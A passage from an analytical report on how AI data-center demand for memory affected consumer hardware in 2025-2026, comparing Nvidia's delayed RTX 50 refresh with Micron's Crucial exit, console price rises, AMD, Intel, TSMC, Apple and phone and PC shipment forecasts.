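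The earlier shortages show that tight supplies don't always stop Nvidia from launching gaming cards. Nvidia protected gamers when they were its main source of income and protecting them cost it little, so it is hard to argue that it once put them first out of loyalty and has now abandoned them. The same priorities could lead it to favor AI customers in 2026, even if its managers feel the same way about games as before.

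Nvidia's help also made less difference to gamers than the end of each mining boom did. Cards became affordable again in 2018 and 2022 because miners stopped buying them.

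## What other chipmakers did with their consumer products

On 3 December 2025, Micron announced it would stop selling memory and storage under its consumer brand, Crucial. According to The Information, Nvidia's managers delayed the RTX 50 refresh that month. Many other companies changed their consumer products during the shortage, but most raised prices and kept selling.

A company can leave a consumer market, delay its products or charge more for them. The table lists each company under the outcome that best fits its main consumer products, though several companies fit more than one.

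| Company | Consumer product | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | Crucial memory and drives | Sales to shops ended | Left |
| Nvidia | RTX 50 refresh | No launch in 2026 | Later |
| TSMC | Phone chips | Apple short of chips in early 2026 | Later |
| Samsung, SK Hynix | Memory for PCs and phones | Steep price increases | Higher price |
| AMD | Radeon cards, console chips | Higher card prices, lower revenue | Higher price |
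| Intel | Arc graphics | Expensive new handhelds, small gain in share | Higher price |
| Apple | iPhones | Nearly steady shipments, price rises forecast | Higher price |
| Sony, Microsoft, Nintendo | Game consoles | Price increases in 2026 | Higher price |

### Micron's exit from Crucial

Micron decided to stop selling Crucial products, which people who build or upgrade their own PCs had been buying for 29 years. Micron (2025) said it would keep shipping them until the end of February 2026 and would honor warranties after that. Its chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, said AI had caused a surge in demand from data centers, and that Micron was leaving the Crucial business "in order to improve supply and support for our larger, strategic customers".

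Nvidia's managers reportedly gave a similar reason for delaying the refresh, but Nvidia has never said so publicly. Micron's statement makes The Information's account more believable, because a company in the same market was openly moving supply away from consumers at the same time.

AI may have sped up Micron's withdrawal from consumer memory, which had already begun. Vortez's *Micron announces exit from Crucial consumer business* notes that Micron dropped Ballistix, its Crucial memory for gamers, in 2022, before the chatbot boom.

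Micron could also redirect its products more easily than Nvidia. The DDR5 chips on a PC memory module are much the same as those on a server module, so Micron only had to sell them to server customers instead. Nvidia can put a spare gaming GPU on a professional card, but not in its largest AI systems.

Micron closed Crucial, its consumer brand, but it still sells memory to companies that make PCs and phones, so someone buying a laptop may still get Micron chips. CRN Asia's *Crucial's 29-year run ends as Micron pivots entirely to enterprise memory* goes too far in describing Samsung and SK Hynix as the only two remaining suppliers of consumer DRAM. The closure did remove a supplier for people who buy memory separately, including many gamers.

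### Samsung, SK Hynix and the new factories

Samsung and SK Hynix kept supplying consumer products, but at much higher prices. In the second quarter of 2026, average prices rose 47% for DRAM and 63% for flash memory, which phones and PCs use for storage, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). The market research firm IDC estimates that AI customers have secured about half of the available supply of both types of memory through long-term agreements and orders.

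IDC expects new memory factories to bring some relief only in the second half of 2028. SK Hynix plans to open the first factory at its new site in Yongin, South Korea, in 2027, when Micron's Idaho factory is also due to start production. Samsung plans to start a new production line at Pyeongtaek in 2028. The extra supply will lag these openings because a new factory starts with small volumes and a wafer takes months to become finished memory.

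Even then, TechSpot reports, much of the new capacity will probably go to AI and server customers first, because sales to them have higher margins. Suppose the industry produces 100 units of memory and AI customers take 50. If it adds 10 units and AI customers take 8 of them, total supply grows by 10%, but supply for everyone else grows by only 4%, from 50 units to 52.

Memory makers expect a long shortage. SK Hynix thinks it will last until 2030, according to TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026). Micron's chief executive thinks it probably won't ease before 2028, according to GamesRadar+'s *As Steam Machine and Xbox are latest to fall to the RAMpocalpyse*. These companies benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. Intel also expects no improvement in 2027, and its forecast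 is more convincing because it has no DRAM to sell and would gain from cheaper PCs.

IDC expects China's largest memory maker, CXMT, to expand in 2028, too late to ease the shortage for anyone who needed a graphics card in 2026. CXMT makes ordinary DRAM for PCs, phones and servers, so its expansion would help gaming cards only indirectly. If PC makers bought more of CXMT's memory, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would have more capacity for other kinds, including GDDR7.

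### Game consoles

Consoles usually get cheaper as they age. Sony's PlayStation 4 cost $400 in 2013, and a slimmer version cost $300 three years later, according to TechRadar's *‘Every price rise this generation has been a test'*. The current consoles have instead become more expensive.

| Console | US launch price | US price, late 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox Series S, 512 GB | $300 (2020) | $500 | 67% |
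| Xbox Series X with disc drive | $500 (2020) | $800 | 60% |
| PlayStation 5 with disc drive | $500 (2020) | $650 | 30% |
| Nintendo Switch 2 | $450 (2025) | $500 | 11% |

Microsoft gave the most specific reason for raising prices. Xbox (2026) said that memory and storage for its consoles had become more than 2.5 times as expensive and that it expected the cost to double again by the fall of 2027. Console makers can't easily absorb this because they typically sell the hardware at a loss and earn the money back on games. The price increase on 1 August was Microsoft's third in 13 months, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft raises Xbox console prices for the third time in 13 months*.

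A rough calculation suggests that Microsoft's explanation is plausible. The research firm TrendForce estimates that memory used to make up about 15% of the cost of a console's components, or $75 if the components cost $500. At 2.5 times the price, the memory would cost about $188 and all the components $613. Memory's share would then be 31%, which is within TrendForce's current estimate of 23% to 42%. The extra $113 is also within the $100 to $150 that Microsoft added in August. If memory prices doubled again, the components would cost another $188.

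Sony and Nintendo were vaguer about the reasons for higher prices. PlayStation (2026) cited "continued pressures in the global economic landscape" for its April price increases, and Nintendo mentioned changes in market conditions. Analysts told TechRadar that inflation, energy costs, US tariffs and the weak yen had also pushed up console prices.

Nintendo raised the price of the Switch 2 by about 20% in Japan but by only 6% in Europe, according to PC Gamer's *Nintendo is raising the price of the Switch 2 later this year* (2026). The console uses the same memory everywhere, so the weak yen or Nintendo's unusually low original price in Japan must explain much of the difference.

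Higher prices came with lower sales. Sony shipped 2.6 million PlayStation 5s in the quarter that ended in September 2026, down from 4 million a year earlier, though its gaming revenue rose by 9%, partly because of the weaker yen. In June, Sony had said it did not want to sell hardware at a significant loss (Lowry, 2026, *PlayStation maker Sony wants to avoid selling hardware "at significant losses"*). Shop prices may not yet reflect the full cost of the memory. Rhys Elliott of the research firm Alinea Analytics told TechRadar that console makers agree on memory prices months ahead, so the effect can take two to four quarters to appear.

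Microsoft also stopped selling the Xbox Series X with 2 TB of storage, the version with the most expensive parts. Nvidia's refresh was similarly vulnerable because it was mostly a memory upgrade.

### AMD's gaming and data center businesses

AMD is the closest comparison to Nvidia because it sells both gaming GPUs and AI accelerators. It also designs the main chips in the PlayStation 5 and the Xbox, so it loses revenue when those consoles sell badly.

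The table compares AMD's third-quarter results from different years. Most of the figures come from a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), and from Kovar's *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026). "Client" is AMD's name for its PC processor business.

| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $9.2 billion | $13.4 billion |
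| Data center share of revenue | 47% | 64% |
| Gaming revenue | $1.3 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Gaming share of revenue | 14% | 6% |
| Data center operating margin | 25% | 34% |
| Client and Gaming operating margin | 21% | 15% |

AMD has therefore moved in the same direction as Nvidia, a few years behind. In the third quarter of 2025, AMD kept only about three cents more from each dollar of data center revenue than from each dollar of consumer revenue. A year later the difference was 18 cents, which gives AMD a much stronger reason to favor data centers when parts are scarce.

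AMD's gaming revenue fell by 40%, which the company blamed on lower sales of console chips and graphics products. Chief executive Lisa Su said that more expensive components had raised the price of whole systems and that consumers had bought less as a result. AMD did not cause the fall by turning gamers away. It supplies console makers with processors, but they arrange the memory themselves, so AMD could not have diverted that memory to AI.

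The fall also looks worse because the previous year was so good. AMD's gaming revenue rose by 181% in the third quarter of 2025, from roughly $460 million (AMD, 2025). The $773 million it earned in the same quarter of 2026 was still about two-thirds more than two years earlier.

Jon Peddie Research's estimates imply that AMD shipped about 1.0 million desktop graphics cards in the third quarter of 2026, up from roughly 0.8 million a year earlier. Even so, AMD's graphics revenue fell, perhaps because card makers were using up GPUs they had bought earlier, or because AMD sold cheaper models and fewer laptop chips. The shipments don't suggest that AMD was rationing desktop cards.

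AMD also had no new generation of Radeon cards, its rival to GeForce, on sale in 2026. Its RX 9000 series came out in March 2025, and Mujtaba's sources said AMD had delayed the successor until 2027. But the RX 9000 series came out 27 months after its own predecessor, and the same gap would put the next launch in June 2027. A 2027 launch would be normal for AMD, unlike Nvidia's missing refresh, so AMD affected gamers more through higher prices than through a delay.

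AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, expects data centers to bring in more than 80% of the company's revenue in 2027, but its consumer business wouldn't necessarily shrink. AMD's 2026 revenue will be about $52 billion if its fourth-quarter forecast is right, and Su expects it to grow by more than 80% in 2027, to at least $94 billion. A fifth of that is about $19 billion, roughly what AMD's businesses outside data centers, including chips for industrial equipment, bring in a year at their current rate.

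AMD also did well in one consumer market during the shortage. Its PC processor revenue rose by 7%, mainly thanks to chips for laptops and mini PCs. It expects the number of PCs sold worldwide to fall by at least 10% in 2027, but expects to do better than the market. New consumer processors appear to be due that year.

### Intel's Arc cards

During the shortage, Intel's share of desktop graphics card shipments rose from almost nothing in early 2025 to 2% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 220,000 cards compared with Nvidia's 10 million. The Arc B580, which Intel launched at $249 in December 2024, has 12 GB of memory, 50% more than Nvidia's RTX 5050 at the same list price.

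Intel has a reason to keep Arc even if it sells few cards, because it builds related graphics designs into its laptop processors and would have to pay for much of the development anyway. It was also preparing Arc G3 chips for handheld gaming PCs in 2026. TechRadar praised the performance of these devices but called their prices "eye-watering".

### TSMC and Apple

TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and Apple, so it has to divide its factory capacity between AI and consumer products. In 2025, its revenue from high-performance computing rose by 48% and accounted for 58% of the total. Revenue from smartphone chips rose by 11%, but its share fell to 29%. In 2020, smartphones brought in nearly half of TSMC's revenue.

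The shift to AI was somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because TSMC also counts chips for PCs and game consoles as high-performance computing. They also show that TSMC was earning more from phone chips than before, so it was not abandoning that business.

Some evidence suggests that phone buyers had to wait. In January 2026, Apple's chief executive Tim Cook told investors that the company could not meet demand for iPhones because too little of the most advanced chip production was available. He said memory had so far had little effect on profits, but he expected a larger effect in the next quarter. Apple's Christmas sales had been unexpectedly strong, so the shortage may have occurred because Apple underestimated demand. The evidence for placing TSMC in the "later" group is therefore limited to one customer's difficulties over a few months.

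Apple is better placed than most phone makers to get through the memory shortage. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by 2.8% in 2027, to 247 million, while Android shipments fall by 15.8% (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Apple's share of the market would then rise from about 23% to 26%.

Higher memory costs affect expensive phones less. If they add $50 to the cost of making a phone, a manufacturer that passes this on has to raise the price of a $150 phone by a third, but a $1,000 phone by only 5%. IDC (2026) found in May that Apple and Samsung had held up well at the expensive end of the market.

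### Phones and PCs

Far more people buy the products in IDC's December forecast than buy graphics cards. The table uses figures from Gangwar and TechSpot, with some earlier values calculated from IDC's growth rates.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 0.95 billion |
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| Smartphone revenue | $576 billion | $638 billion | $650 billion |
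| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

If IDC is right, phone makers will sell a quarter fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025 but take in 13% more money. IDC also expects PC prices to rise by 15.7% in 2027 and shipments to fall by 11.2%, which would leave revenue about 3% higher. The manufacturers' profits may still fall, since much of the extra money goes to the memory makers.

Phone companies shipped 255.3 million smartphones in the third quarter of 2026, 22% fewer than a year earlier and the largest drop on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) had forecast a 16.7% fall for the full year. In December, IDC reduced the expected fall for 2026 to 14% but cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones.

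IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. That drop of about 353 million is larger than the drop in the whole market, so IDC must expect shipments of more expensive phones to rise slightly. Some of those more expensive phones will be ones that used to cost less than $200.

In May, IDC expected phone shipments in 2026 to fall by 23% in the Middle East and Africa but by only 6.3% in North America, where 60% of the phones shipped early in the year cost more than $800. A manufacturer whose cheapest phone now costs $250 has in effect left the market for someone with $150 to spend, even if its accounts show only a higher average price. Nvidia has likewise in effect left the market for a gamer who could afford an RTX 5050 at $249 but not at $420.

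### Companies with no AI customers

Sony and Nintendo raised prices even though they don't sell AI data center equipment and so had no better-paying customers to divert scarce memory to. Expensive parts, exchange rates and tariffs were enough to cause those increases, and the same factors could be enough to explain many of the price increases on graphics cards.

Micron and Nvidia both had AI customers competing with consumers for the same parts or production capacity. Micron closed a consumer brand, and Nvidia reportedly held back a finished product. Both decisions would be expected if the companies were influenced by a preference for AI customers as well as by the cost of memory. AMD is a partial exception because its AI business is growing fast, yet it apparently shipped more desktop cards than the year before. However, there is no reliable report of a finished Radeon refresh that AMD could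 have held back.

Microsoft is harder to classify because it runs some of the world's largest AI data centers and also sells the Xbox. It raised console prices more than Sony or Nintendo did, and its data centers need much of the same memory as its consoles. Elliott gave TechRadar a different explanation, saying that consoles matter less to Microsoft now that it also sells its games on PlayStation and PC.

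Valve, the owner of Steam, provides the best evidence that cost alone can delay a product. In November 2025 it announced the Steam Machine, a small gaming PC for the living room, and planned to release it early in 2026. In February 2026, Valve said that shortages and rising prices of memory and storage had forced it to reconsider both the launch date and the price. Valve has no AI data center business to protect, so the same shortages and prices alone could have forced Nvidia to postpone its refresh.
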